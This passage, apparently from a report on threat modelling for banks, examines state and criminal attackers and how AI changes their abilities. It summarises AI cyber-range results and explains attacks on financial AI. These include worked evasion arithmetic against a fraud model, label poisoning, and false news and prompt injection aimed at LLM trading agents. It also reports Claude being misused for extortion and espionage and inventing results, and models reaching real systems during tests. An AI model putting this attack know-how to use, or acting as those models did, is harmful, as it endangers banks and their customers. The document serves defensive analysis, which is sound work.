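The Bybit theft is no longer the largest of its kind. The exchange Binance lost $6.3 billion in 2026, according to ynet's *בלי משרד, דובר או אתר* (2026), an Israeli news report. That is most of the $7.4 billion in cryptocurrency that North Korea had stolen in 2026, and it had stolen $12.8 billion since 2017, according to *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* by TRM Labs, a company that traces stolen cryptocurrency. ynet blames the Binance theft on TraderTraitor, the FBI's name for the activity behind the Bybit theft, and describes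 a group that poses as recruiters on LinkedIn and breaks into software suppliers. Euronews' *North Korean hackers suspected in €332.8m crypto heist* (2026) reported that North Korean hackers were suspected of another large theft in September.

These sums change the budget row of the profile. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations. Thefts of $12.8 billion over about ten years average nearly $1.3 billion a year, so the programme may well pay for itself. This comparison is rough, because outsiders don't know how much of the money is left after laundering. North Korea still relies on criminals to launder it. Daodu (2026), in *A Chinese Network Laundered More Than $1 Billion*, reports a claim by a blockchain investigator known as ZachXBT that one Chinese network laundered more than $1 billion for Lazarus.

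### Attacks that brought in no money

A denial-of-service attack floods a website with so much traffic that real customers cannot get through. From December 2011 to about May 2013, attackers did this to 46 companies, most of them in the US financial sector. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Charges Against Seven Iranians* (2016) reports attacks on more than 176 days. From September 2012, the attacks came almost every week, between Tuesday and Thursday during US business hours. They cut off hundreds of thousands of customers and cost the banks tens of millions of dollars, but the attackers stole no customer data.

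The seven men worked for two private computer companies in Iran that prosecutors say the Revolutionary Guard sponsored. One received credit towards his compulsory military service for his hacking. Another had trained Iranian intelligence staff. Iran denied ever supporting such actions (The Iran Primer, *US Indicts Iranians Suspected of Cyberattacks*), and the charges remain allegations.

Seven people working for about 17 months come closest to OC3 on RAND's scale, although Nish and Naumaan call the attacks basic and the lasting damage minimal. The campaign shows why a crude method is poor evidence that an attacker is a criminal. A criminal gang could have run the same attacks, but it would probably have demanded payment to stop. These attackers never needed to break into a bank or move any money, so no payment control could have hindered them.

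In June 2025, during Israel's air strikes on Iran, a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow said it had erased data at Iran's state-owned Bank Sepah. About a day later, attackers took more than $90 million from Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and Predatory Sparrow claimed that attack too, according to *Pro-Israel group hacks Iranian crypto exchange for $90 million* (Weiss, 2025). The attackers sent the money to addresses for which almost certainly nobody holds a key, so neither they nor Nobitex can spend it. SecurityWeek reported that they also exposed the exchange's source code.

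The attackers threw away $90 million, so they were not seeking profit. Arda Akartuna of the analytics firm Elliptic told The Independent that his firm had not seen an attack of this type before, and that even politically motivated hackers rarely give up the chance to make money. Freezing the funds could not limit the damage, which was complete as soon as the transfers went through.

The attackers' identity is less clear. The press describes Predatory Sparrow as pro-Israel, and its targets fit Israel's interests, but a skilled group of activists acting alone would also fit this evidence. The claim that Bank Sepah's data was erased comes from the group itself, which had reason to exaggerate. The group said it chose Sepah because the bank helped to fund Iran's military.

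Nobitex survived the attack. In June 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned it and said the exchange had handled more than half of all Iranian inflows of digital assets in 2025, according to the law firm Willkie (2026). If the attackers wanted to punish Nobitex and embarrass the government, they succeeded. But they may have wanted to close the exchange, so a threat model should allow for a second attempt.

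### State attacks on banks in 2026

The best-supported state attack on finance in 2026 is the theft from Binance, an exchange. The evidence for attacks on banks is weaker. On 13 June, a cyberattack disrupted services at four Iranian banks, including Bank Melli and Bank Saderat. It hit communication infrastructure that the four shared, according to The News International's *Four Iranian banks hit by cyberattack, prompting major service disruptions* (2026). Iran's banking council said that nobody had accessed customer information or deleted data, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Cyberattack disrupts services at four Iranian banks, state media says*, but the council had good reason to play down the damage.

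None of these reports identifies an attacker. Xinhua's *"Limited" cyberattack disrupts 4 Iranian banks' services* (2026) adds that several Iranian banks had been attacked over the previous year, sometimes when regional tensions were high. That timing makes a hostile state a reasonable suspect, but an extortionist could also have attacked at such a time. A bank can still learn from the case without knowing who was responsible, because the four banks lost services together through a shared system.

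In August, Pape (2026) reported in *What banks can do about the latest Chinese hacking campaign* that financial institutions were among more than 300 US organisations robbed in a 2024 campaign. A campaign may be called Chinese whether China's government ordered it, tolerated it or knew nothing about it.

### Do the two types hold up?

One objection to dividing attackers into criminals and states is that the two overlap in these cases. North Korea is a state that robs banks. The men accused of attacking American banks for Iran worked for private companies. When the US Treasury sanctioned Nobitex, it linked the exchange to wallets of ransomware gangs affiliated with the Revolutionary Guard. A government may also protect other criminals as long as they don't attack its own banks.

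Attackers also imitate one another, deliberately or not. WannaCry demanded ransoms as criminals do, but US prosecutors say a state-sponsored team wrote it. It spread using EternalBlue, which Nish and Naumaan cite as an example of a state's tools leaking into general use. Prosecutors say Lazarus posed as recruiters to get into American defence companies, and ynet describes the same trick in TraderTraitor's thefts. Someone who sees only the fake job offer cannot tell whether the sender wants missile designs or cryptocurrency.

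The division between criminals and states fails as a way of sorting organisations. It works better as two columns of traits, because a single attacker's profile can draw on both. TraderTraitor, a state-directed thief, has the budget, patience and indifference to arrest of a state, but the aim of a criminal and the same need to cash out. Because of that need, a bank can expect payment delays and quick freezes to hurt the group. Charging the hackers seems to achieve little, since the thefts grew much larger after the charges against Lazarus members. Their launderers are easier to reach, and one of them, Alaumary, agreed to plead guilty.

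The Iranian contractors differ from these thieves in almost every row that matters to a defender. They worked for companies and used networks of hijacked computers, as many criminals do, but they did not need to cash out and did not mind the public noticing. Banks needed enough capacity to absorb the traffic and another way for customers to reach their accounts. Grouping North Korea and Iran under "nation state" would have hidden these differences.

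Attributes are also harder to fake than labels. A state can easily leave a ransom note or write code comments in another language. To pass convincingly as a thief, it would also have to collect and launder the money, which takes effort and exposes it to investigators. A thief who wanted to look like Predatory Sparrow would have to give up the money. What an attacker gives up or risks is therefore better evidence of its aim than the tools it uses.

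Attackers are hardest to classify before they have done anything visible. An intruder who hides in a payment system for six months could be a patient thief, a spy or a state securing access for a later crisis, and may change plans or sell the access. The public record is less helpful here because it favours attacks that people notice. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. Descriptions of quiet state attackers therefore rest on thinner evidence than descriptions of thieves, and the team should write at least two profiles for any unexplained intruder.

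Prosecution, sanctions and some insurance claims are among the purposes that still require a label for the attacker, but a bank usually has to act before anyone can agree on one. In autumn 2026, attackers using AI tools hit at least five South Korean lenders and exposed customers' personal information. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike suspected a Chinese-speaking attacker who wanted money, while the police were still trying to establish whether one person or an organised group was responsible.

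If CrowdStrike is right, the attackers' obvious next step is to defraud the customers whose details leaked, so the bank should add checks on new payees and changed phone numbers. If a state was collecting intelligence, those checks would achieve nothing, and the bank would need to find out whether the leaked records include officials or defence suppliers, warn them, and search its network for access the intruder kept for later. The bank can start both responses on the same day, without knowing the attacker's name or nationality.

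## Estimating what AI adds to each attacker's abilities

Budget, patience and access describe what an attacker could do with people alone. The team now has to estimate uplift, which is how much more the same attacker can do with current AI models than without them. Uplift varies across the stages of an attack, so a single figure for "AI risk" will mislead.

### What the number should measure

A thief's decision comes down to a short calculation. Let C be the cost of one attempt, p the chance of gaining control of a payment, q the chance of then keeping the money, and V the amount. On average, the attempt pays if

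p × q × V > C.

Suppose an attempt takes £20,000 of skilled labour, one attempt in ten succeeds, and the thief keeps the money from one in five of those successes. The target must hold at least £1 million to be worth robbing. If AI cuts the cost to £500 and changes nothing else, £25,000 is enough. If AI also doubles the chance of getting in, the figure falls to £12,500. Small lenders and payment firms that were not worth a skilled gang's time become worth attacking.

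The thief's total income may not grow nearly as fast. If his accomplices can launder at most £300,000 a month, a hundred successful break-ins will bring in no more than that until he recruits more accomplices.

For a state that wants intelligence or disruption, q drops out of the calculation, and C rarely affects its decisions because the public pays. Such a state runs short of skilled staff and ways to stay hidden. AI helps it most by letting the same officers watch 500 firms instead of 50, or by reading stolen records that nobody had time to read.

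Laboratory tests supply evidence about C and p. They supply almost none about q.

### "The Last Ones"

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier AI models, built the most widely cited test, "The Last Ones". It simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sub-networks. An attack takes 32 steps, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete them.

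*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a test in which an AI agent tries to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The agent has to map the network, steal passwords, move from one machine to the next and figure out how unfamiliar software works. It gets standard security tools and up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. The designers grouped the steps into nine milestones, so a failed attempt still shows how far the agent got.

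AISI made the test easier than a real attack. It planted the weaknesses and started the agent inside the network. The network has no security staff or defensive software, and the agent faces no penalty for setting off alerts.

In their July 2026 bulletin, Aldasoro and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, was the first model to complete all 32 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a few weeks later, also took over the whole network in some of its ten attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks in AISI's separate set of short hacking tests, and Mythos Preview passed 68.6%.

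Scores on "The Last Ones" kept rising. When AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, it finished the attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, because the gap could easily be luck. The Decoder reported that by summer GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result, ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

Criminals may care more about open-weight models, which anyone can download, strip of safeguards and run in private. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June, reached step 11 on average. Kimi K3, a later model, reached step 17 and completed the attack once in ten attempts, according to NIST, the US standards agency. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. AISI estimated that open models trail the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, but warned that this estimate does not predict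 whether open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

### A harder network

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a harder test than "The Last Ones", which was previously AISI's hardest. The target is a simulated company with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in and reached the goal in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs is fairly strong evidence of a high success rate, because a model with a true rate below about 78% would achieve this less than one time in twenty.

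*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. These medians are better for planning than the fastest run, which press coverage led with and which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

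The limits of such tests are clearest in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The test network had automated security controls, but nobody was monitoring it or responding to attacks. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, although they still had no passwords. The test is therefore good evidence about whether models can move through a hardened network, weaker evidence about whether they can get into one from outside, and no evidence about whether they can stay hidden for a year, as a spy would need to.

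AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a criminal using the public version would not get the same results. But the models had no internet access, which a real attacker would have, and AISI describes its result as a lower bound.

### What one attempt costs

Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens, and price that at what cloud customers pay. AISI has published its own figures for runs of the same length. They are far lower:

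| Model | Aldasoro and colleagues | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | $5,000–$10,000 | not given |
| Claude Opus | about a fifth of that (Opus 4.8) | roughly $85 (Opus 4.5 and 4.6) |
| GLM-5.2 | not given | $46 |
| DeepSeek | $50–$100 | $1.19 (V4-Pro) |

For Opus, the bulletin's cost estimate is 12 to 24 times AISI's. The estimates cover different versions of the model, but the main reason for the gap is probably how each counts repeated text. An agent sends its growing record of the attack back to the model at every step, and AI companies usually charge much less for text the model has already processed. If most of the 100 million tokens are repeats, AISI's figure is closer to what an attacker would pay. A team that wants a cautious threat model should therefore use the lower figure.

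At an illustrative rate of $150 an hour, 20 hours of a human expert's time costs $3,000. On the bulletin's figures, Mythos Preview cost more than the expert in July. Its advantage then was supply, because a gang could run 50 copies on the same night, whereas 50 skilled hackers willing to rob banks are hard to find, and one of them might talk to the police. By December, the median cost of beating a much harder network was $168, so AI was cheaper too.

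### What the price leaves out

These prices are per attempt, so dividing them by the success rate gives the average cost of a successful attack. Mythos Preview succeeds in six of ten attempts, so a success costs roughly $8,300 to $16,700 at the bulletin's prices. GPT-5.5 succeeds in only three of ten, but each attempt costs a fifth as much, which brings the cost of a success down to $3,300 to $6,700. A low price per attempt doesn't help an attacker if the model never completes the attack. DeepSeek V4-Pro costs $1.19 per attempt, but it got less far than GLM-5.2, which stalled around step 11.

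On a defended network, failures also raise the alarm. Suppose each attempt succeeds with chance p, and each failure has a chance d of alerting the bank, which then throws the attacker out for good. If the attacker keeps trying until one of these happens, the chance of eventual success is

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d).

When nobody is watching, d is zero and even a poor model eventually gets in. With d at 30%, a model that succeeds on one attempt in ten has only a 27% chance of getting in, while one that succeeds on six in ten has an 83% chance. Monitoring is therefore most effective against attackers with weak, cheap tools. AISI's test networks have no defenders, so a bank cannot work out its own d from AISI's scores and has to measure it by testing its own staff and systems.

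The prices also exclude the cost of finding a target, getting the first foothold, paying someone to supervise the agents, and replacing accounts when the AI company closes them. The most important omission is cash-out. "The Last Ones" ends when the attacker copies a database, but someone robbing a bank still has to get the money out after reaching the payment system.

### Experiments that count the money

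One line of research does measure proceeds, using smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold cryptocurrency and pay it out by fixed rules. If the rules contain a mistake, someone can exploit it to make the program pay them. Researchers can copy the contract and the blockchain onto their own computers, let an AI agent attack the copy, and see how much the agent would have taken.

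*AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits* (Anthropic, 2025) tested ten AI models on 405 contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. Between them, the models produced working attacks on 207, worth $550.1 million in simulated funds. Some models' training data may have included accounts of the original thefts, so the study separately examined 34 contracts robbed after March 2025, too recently to be in the training data. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together broke 19 of these, worth $4.6 million.

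Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 then searched 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Each found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 over all the contracts cost $3,476, which leaves a profit of $218. That profit is small, but it came from models that are now more than a year old.

The $550 million shows what the agents could do with contracts already known to be breakable. When they had to find the breakable contracts themselves, they earned $218. A threat model needs the $218 figure, because a real attacker also has to search for breakable contracts.

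Smart contracts are also unusually exposed to attack. Their code is often public, so an attacker can rehearse on an exact copy thousands of times without anyone noticing, and no bank can recall the payment. An attacker targeting a bank's payment system has neither advantage. The experiments also measure only the theft from the contract, not the laundering that the thief would still have to do. The results therefore apply most directly to exchanges and other firms that hold customers' cryptocurrency.

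### What happened in real attacks

In real incidents, the AI's role is usually harder to detect than the damage. A server's logs may record thousands of fast, varied requests, but showing that a model chose them takes more evidence. The AI company can see much more because it has a record of what the attacker asked for and what the model did.

In August 2025, Anthropic's threat intelligence report described a criminal who had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Claude helped to break in, chose what to copy and analysed victims' finances to set the demand. Anthropic could read the sessions, so there is little doubt that AI did this work. The criminal's profit is unknown because the report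 does not establish what the victims paid.

In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign it had detected in September. The attackers tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. They had told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at four to six important decisions per campaign. The attackers relied mostly on ordinary, publicly available tools. Claude sometimes hindered them by inventing results, such as passwords that did not work.

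Anthropic said with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. Some security researchers criticised it for not publishing the technical evidence outsiders would need to check this. So the claim about AI's role is better supported than the claim about the state. Anthropic had reasons both to publicise the case and to play it down, because it showed how capable the company's model was and that its safeguards had failed.

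Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reports that at least seven institutions lost personal data on at least 68,000 people in the autumn 2026 bank breaches, including their incomes and borrowing history. Officials believe the attackers used Artex, a Chinese tool that directs AI agents to probe and attack networks. President Lee Jae Myung said more cautiously that signs of AI agents had emerged in at least some of the attacks. AI involvement is therefore likely but unconfirmed. Pape (2026), in *AI-linked hacks hit Korean banks through loan-agent sites*, adds that the attackers got in through loan-agent sites and that the apparent security failures were ordinary. A patient human could probably have found the same openings, though perhaps not at seven institutions at nearly the same time.

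India's case is the most relevant to payments because the attacks moved money out of the victim firms. In November the national cyber response team, CERT-In, warned of unauthorised payments at financial firms and at companies that process payouts. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) explains that the attackers changed business records or approval relationships and then let the normal payment process run. The systems raised no alert because every payment looked properly approved. CERT-In did not say how much was taken or who was responsible. A second agency, the Indian Cybercrime Coordination Centre, described attacks worth several crore rupees (one crore is 10 million), which could be a modest sum for a bank.

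CERT-In says that in a campaign against Indian firms, AI agents cut the time between first access and final damage from days to a few hours. This speed may be the most valuable thing AI gives a thief. A bank that reviews changed supplier details every morning would catch a three-day operation but miss one that starts and ends overnight. However, CERT-In has not published evidence showing how much of the speed came from AI, and a well-rehearsed human team can also move fast.

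Some of the clearest evidence about live systems comes from incidents that involved no attacker. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, while undergoing security tests, models made by OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google got through to real systems. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. Smalley adds that Australian officials blamed OpenAI agents for a breach of the national Medicare database. These incidents weaken the objection that agents succeed only in laboratories, and suggest that an agent often does not need its most advanced skills on real networks.

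### Does AI bring criminals up to state level?

RAND's scale separates levels of attackers largely by people, time and money. An operation typical of a leading state-sponsored group (OC4) takes about 100 professionals and a year. If an agent does a professional's work for a few hundred dollars, a gang of five can buy that much labour. The Zero Energy runs support the premise that agents can do such work, because the models did original research as well as following known recipes. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level. If open models keep trailing the frontier by four to seven months, criminals will soon have models with such abilities and no safeguards.

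By contrast, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November 2026 that the AI tools used in recent attacks gave attackers nothing that a typical attacker could not already get (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, but none exploited new weaknesses. Attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. They were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that future tools might be quieter. It thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

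Three weeks earlier, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had forecast an unprecedented rise in incidents, but he too said this was not because AI had "invented new ways to attack us". Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that experts had not at that point seen exploitation rise in line with the large number of newly discovered flaws. The NCSC judged in its annual review (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026) that AI was unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally.

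Then, on the day AISI released the Zero Energy results, NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The agency's tone had changed since November, but the two assessments can both be right. In November it was describing what attackers were doing, mostly with cheap open models or illegally resold access, whereas the December warning concerned the best models in existence. The difference between the assessments roughly reflects how long frontier abilities take to reach criminals.

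The disagreement is mainly about how much of a state's advantage consists of technical work. Aldasoro and colleagues explain that AI is so good at hacking because an intrusion is a sequence of steps, and the computer shows immediately whether each one worked. Bribing a clerk, or placing an employee and waiting three years for a promotion, provides no such feedback. AI can draft the messages for both, but it cannot practise them repeatedly on a copy of the person it needs to persuade.

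States also keep an edge in the hardest technical work, though it is shrinking. Under OpenAI's definition, a model is "Critical" if it can build working attacks on undisclosed flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from only a general goal. AISI's results support the second criterion. On the first, the security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra against real software and hardware. The model found and exploited several unknown flaws, including some in widely used programs, but it failed against most medium and hard targets and every target in the top "elite" class. A state agency with secret methods for attacking such targets still has something that criminals cannot buy from an AI company. The agency can use AI too, so a criminal who can do what a state could do in 2025 would still be behind a state in 2026.

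AI also helps defenders, which offsets some of what attackers gain. Firefox's monthly security fixes rose sixfold after Mythos Preview was announced. Aldasoro and colleagues still expect the costs to favour attackers, because a defender must protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. The NCSC's Dave Chismon agrees for the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

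On this evidence, AI brings criminals much closer to states at breaking in, but hardly closer at operations that need trusted people and long waits. The NCSC's description fits the attacks seen so far better than the claim that AI makes the two equal. Even if AI only makes existing techniques cheaper, a bank that relied on being too small or too dull to attack has lost that protection.

### Encryption

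Secret methods may matter most in encryption, which protects payment messages and proves who sent them. For example, officials might urge banks to move faster to newer forms of encryption because someone has found a weakness in a current one, without revealing the details.

Without those details, a bank could not work out which of its connections were at risk or how much an attack would cost, and it should not assume that AI had found the weakness. A state would be the more likely attacker, because it can record encrypted traffic today and wait years to read it. The bank would benefit from adding a column to its inventory, before any such warning comes, showing which type of encryption each payment connection uses and how quickly staff could replace it.

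### Writing the estimate down

For each attacker, the team can record how AI changes the cost of an attempt, the chance of getting in, the time the attack takes and, for thieves, the chance of keeping the money. It should give ranges and say where each comes from. For the thief who wants to control the payment agent, the team might estimate that an attempt with AI costs between $50 and $5,000, is twice as likely to get in, and takes hours instead of days. It might leave the chance of keeping the money unchanged for lack of evidence. For the state that wants to stop payments, the team might leave the cost blank and record, as a guess, that the same staff could prepare attacks on ten times as many banks.

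Each entry also needs an expiry date. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If open models continue to lag by four to seven months, criminals could download a comparable model between mid-March and mid-June 2027. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, which suggests that open models may take longer to catch up. Even so, a bank that reviews its threat model once a year could miss the change.

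## How AI systems in finance are attacked

A thief who breaks into a bank's network can change its records himself. He may not need to, because he may be able to get the bank's AI to make the wrong decision for him, sometimes with nothing more than a stolen card. The main methods need very different access, and some pay off much sooner than others. The times here are rough:

| Method | What the attacker does | Access needed | Time before it pays |
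|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Changes an input so that a trained model misjudges it | A card or account to make payments with | Minutes |
| Data poisoning | Corrupts the data a model learns from or consults | A way to write to that data, some of which is public | Minutes for data the model consults, months for training data |
| Backdoor | Plants hidden behaviour that a chosen signal sets off | The training data, the training software or the finished model, at the bank or at a supplier | Months or years |
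| Prompt injection | Hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads | A way to send the agent a document or message | Minutes to days |
| Model theft | Takes the model's files, or imitates it from its answers | A break-in, an insider, or many answers from the model | Indirect: it makes evasion easier |

### Evasion

In the standard formulation of evasion, x is the list of numbers that describes a payment and f(x) is the model's decision. The attacker looks for the smallest change δ that crosses the decision boundary, the line between payments the model allows and payments it blocks:

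minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x),

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. For a linear model, which adds up weighted features and blocks a payment if the total s(x) is above a threshold t, the smallest change has length

(s(x) − t) ÷ ‖w‖,

where w is the list of weights.

The formula comes largely from research on image recognition, where the attacker wants a change too small for a person to notice. As Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, point out, a card thief doesn't have that worry, because investigators look at only a few of the most suspicious payments. He has other limits. The altered payment must be valid, it must cost less than it gains, and it must fit the account's history, which he usually cannot see or edit. His real problem is therefore closer to

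maximise V(x + δ) − C(δ), where x + δ is a valid payment that the model allows.

V is the money he would receive and C is what the change costs him.

Suppose a bank scores payments with

s = 2a + 3n + 2d + 2h,

where a is the amount in thousands of pounds, n is 1 if the payee is new, d is 1 if the device is new, and h is what the account has already sent that day, also in thousands. The bank blocks any payment that scores above 7. A thief with a customer's password tries to send £2,000 to an accomplice from his own laptop. The payment scores 4 + 3 + 2 = 9, and the bank blocks it.

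The standard formula gives a smallest change of length 2 ÷ √21 ≈ 0.44. This change lowers the amount to about £1,810, makes the payee 71% new and the device 81% new, and has the account send minus £190 earlier in the day. No such payment exists, so the thief has two realistic options. He can send £1,000, which scores exactly 7 and goes through. If he then tries to send another £1,000, the money already sent adds 2 points and the bank blocks the payment, assuming it still treats the payee and the device as new. Or he can send the full £2,000 from the customer's own phone, which also scores 7 and is the better choice if getting control of the phone costs him less than £1,000.

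Researchers who ignore these limits can badly misjudge the risk. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested fraud and credit models on four public datasets, one of them from the US lender Lending Club. It included attacks on a neural network that predicts loan defaults, and assumed that the attacker knew the network's inner workings. When the attack could change any field and impossible records were discarded afterwards, an average of 3.7 successful attacks remained. When the attack obeyed the rules for valid records from the start and changed only fields that a borrower can influence, 2,832 succeeded, in a test set of roughly 27,000 loans. One rule was that the monthly payment must match the loan's amount, length and interest rate. A £10,000 loan over 36 months at 1% a month has a monthly payment of £332, so a record that gives £300 is invalid.

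On a dataset of online card payments, limiting the attacker to the fields he controls had the opposite effect, cutting successful attacks from about 94 to 4. Zeng, Bi and colleagues explain that the loan model relied on information borrowers supply, such as income and loan purpose, while the card model relied more on data held inside the payment platform. A bank can therefore get a first idea of its exposure by measuring how much of a model's accuracy comes from fields that customers can change. The counts overstate the danger in one respect, because they include any changed decision, even one that reclassifies a good borrower as bad. The experiments also limited the size of each change in statistical units rather than money, so they do not show which attacks would be profitable.

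A real thief cannot see inside the model, and every test he makes is an actual fraud attempt that may lose him a card. Lunghi and colleagues wrote a program for this situation that chooses the details a thief controls, observes whether the payment goes through, and adjusts the next attempt. They tested it on simulated card payments, without letting it see the histories of cards and shops. The program got 80% of its first 300 frauds past a neural network, and 97% of its first 4,000. Against a random forest, which combines many decision trees, only 24% and 28% got through. Both models had missed just under a fifth of ordinary frauds, so a bank that compared them on past fraud would have thought them equally good.

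Despite this, tree-based models, which the European banks in Singh and colleagues' workshops mostly used, are not reliably safe. On real card payments from 2013, the program's success rate against a random forest was between 64% and 91% over 4,000 attempts, depending on how many features it could see or control. The test conditions were artificial, however: half the payments were fraudulent, the program's controls over the 2013 data were chosen at random, and few thieves have thousands of stolen cards. But this thief needs much less than the one in earlier research on card fraud, which assumed that he had malware on the customer's device and could read past payments.

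Evasion suits thieves, including those who steal for a state, because it brings in money immediately and doesn't require breaking into a system. A state under sanctions might also use it to get its payments past screening and money-laundering checks. It is of little use to saboteurs, who would have to alter other people's payments to get them blocked.

### Poisoning what a model learns

Fraud models learn from past payments or insurance claims that staff or customers have labelled as fraudulent or honest. An attacker who can change those labels, for example by bribing someone at a company that labels claims, can teach the model to treat his kind of fraud as honest.

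The number of labels an attacker must corrupt is uncertain. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, describes a 2025 experiment in which Kure and colleagues randomly swapped labels in insurance claims data. With 5% of the labels wrong, the share of frauds the model caught fell from 88% to 47%. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) labelled malicious network traffic as harmless and found almost no effect at 5%. Two models that read a table of labelled examples before each prediction were still more than 99% accurate. At 20%, one was 98.9% accurate and the other fell to 88%.

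Part of the difference may come from how rare fraud is. Nassiri and colleagues used equal numbers of harmless and malicious records. In a file of 100,000 claims with 1,000 frauds, mislabelling 5% of the claims would create 5,000 wrong labels, five times the number of frauds, which could overwhelm the genuine examples of fraud. Overall accuracy would hardly reflect the damage, because a model that called every claim honest would be 99% accurate.

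At banks like those in Singh and colleagues' workshops, poisoned labels would take effect only when staff next retrained the model, and a thief might have lost his accounts by then. Training data is therefore a better target for an insider who earns a steady income from fraud, or for a state that wants a bank's checks to fail over a long period.

### False news and false records

Attackers can get quicker results by targeting the data a model consults while it works. On 23 April 2013, a hacking group called the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that US shares lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes. Before AI agents, researchers who studied attacks on trading algorithms mostly altered the price data. One 2021 method, described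 by Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, changed a single day's price in each window of data the model read. Anyone can post false news, but few attackers could alter prices this way in a real exchange's data feed.

Wang and Saxena tested how false news affects an AI trading agent. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini, read prices and news for 15 US stocks and decided whether to buy, sell or hold. The attacker could only post in public. Over about 10,000 decisions, including the follow-up tests, fabricated information changed the agent's decision 62% of the time, compared with 14% for text that tried to override its instructions. Two short false reports about company executives worked on every stock. The agent responded more to signs of credibility than to the claim itself, and one report failed completely when it no longer named a source.

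GPT-4o-mini is old and cheap. Wang and Saxena argue that people who trade this way need speed and low cost, but they also tested other models. Five of the strongest attacks changed GPT-4o's decision 44% of the time and GPT-5's 45% of the time. When the researchers placed false stories among ordinary headlines, the attacks succeeded against four small and mid-sized models from three companies in 46% to 72% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack when a label marked the text as adversarial, but without the label the attacks succeeded 46% of the time. Tests that label the attack can therefore make a cautious model look immune. None of these models is at today's frontier, so the percentages may be too high for the newest ones.

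An attacker can change an agent's trades without making money from them. A single false story led the agent to trade about $16,000 of shares, most of what it could spend, but hardly changed the value of its account. In a repeated campaign that pushed the agent to buy, the victims ended up $1,309 better off on average, because the market rose. To profit, the attacker would have to trade ahead of the agents. Wang and Saxena put the gain at very roughly $10 per agent, so an attacker would need 10,000 agents reading the same post to make $100,000, as well as their own capital and a brokerage account in somebody's name. Most thieves would find this unattractive, but a state that wants to disturb a market doesn't need to make a profit, and can post the same story for almost nothing.

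Other experiments have produced smaller effects. Wang and Saxena cite AutoRedTrader, which refines its misinformation using the victim's reactions but succeeded only 27% of the time on Bitcoin data. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) replayed one month of US share prices to agents that each started with $5,000. An agent that chose its own tools earned 11.6% with genuine news and 5.3% with false news. An agent that followed fixed steps earned 5.8% with false news and kept its holdings diversified.

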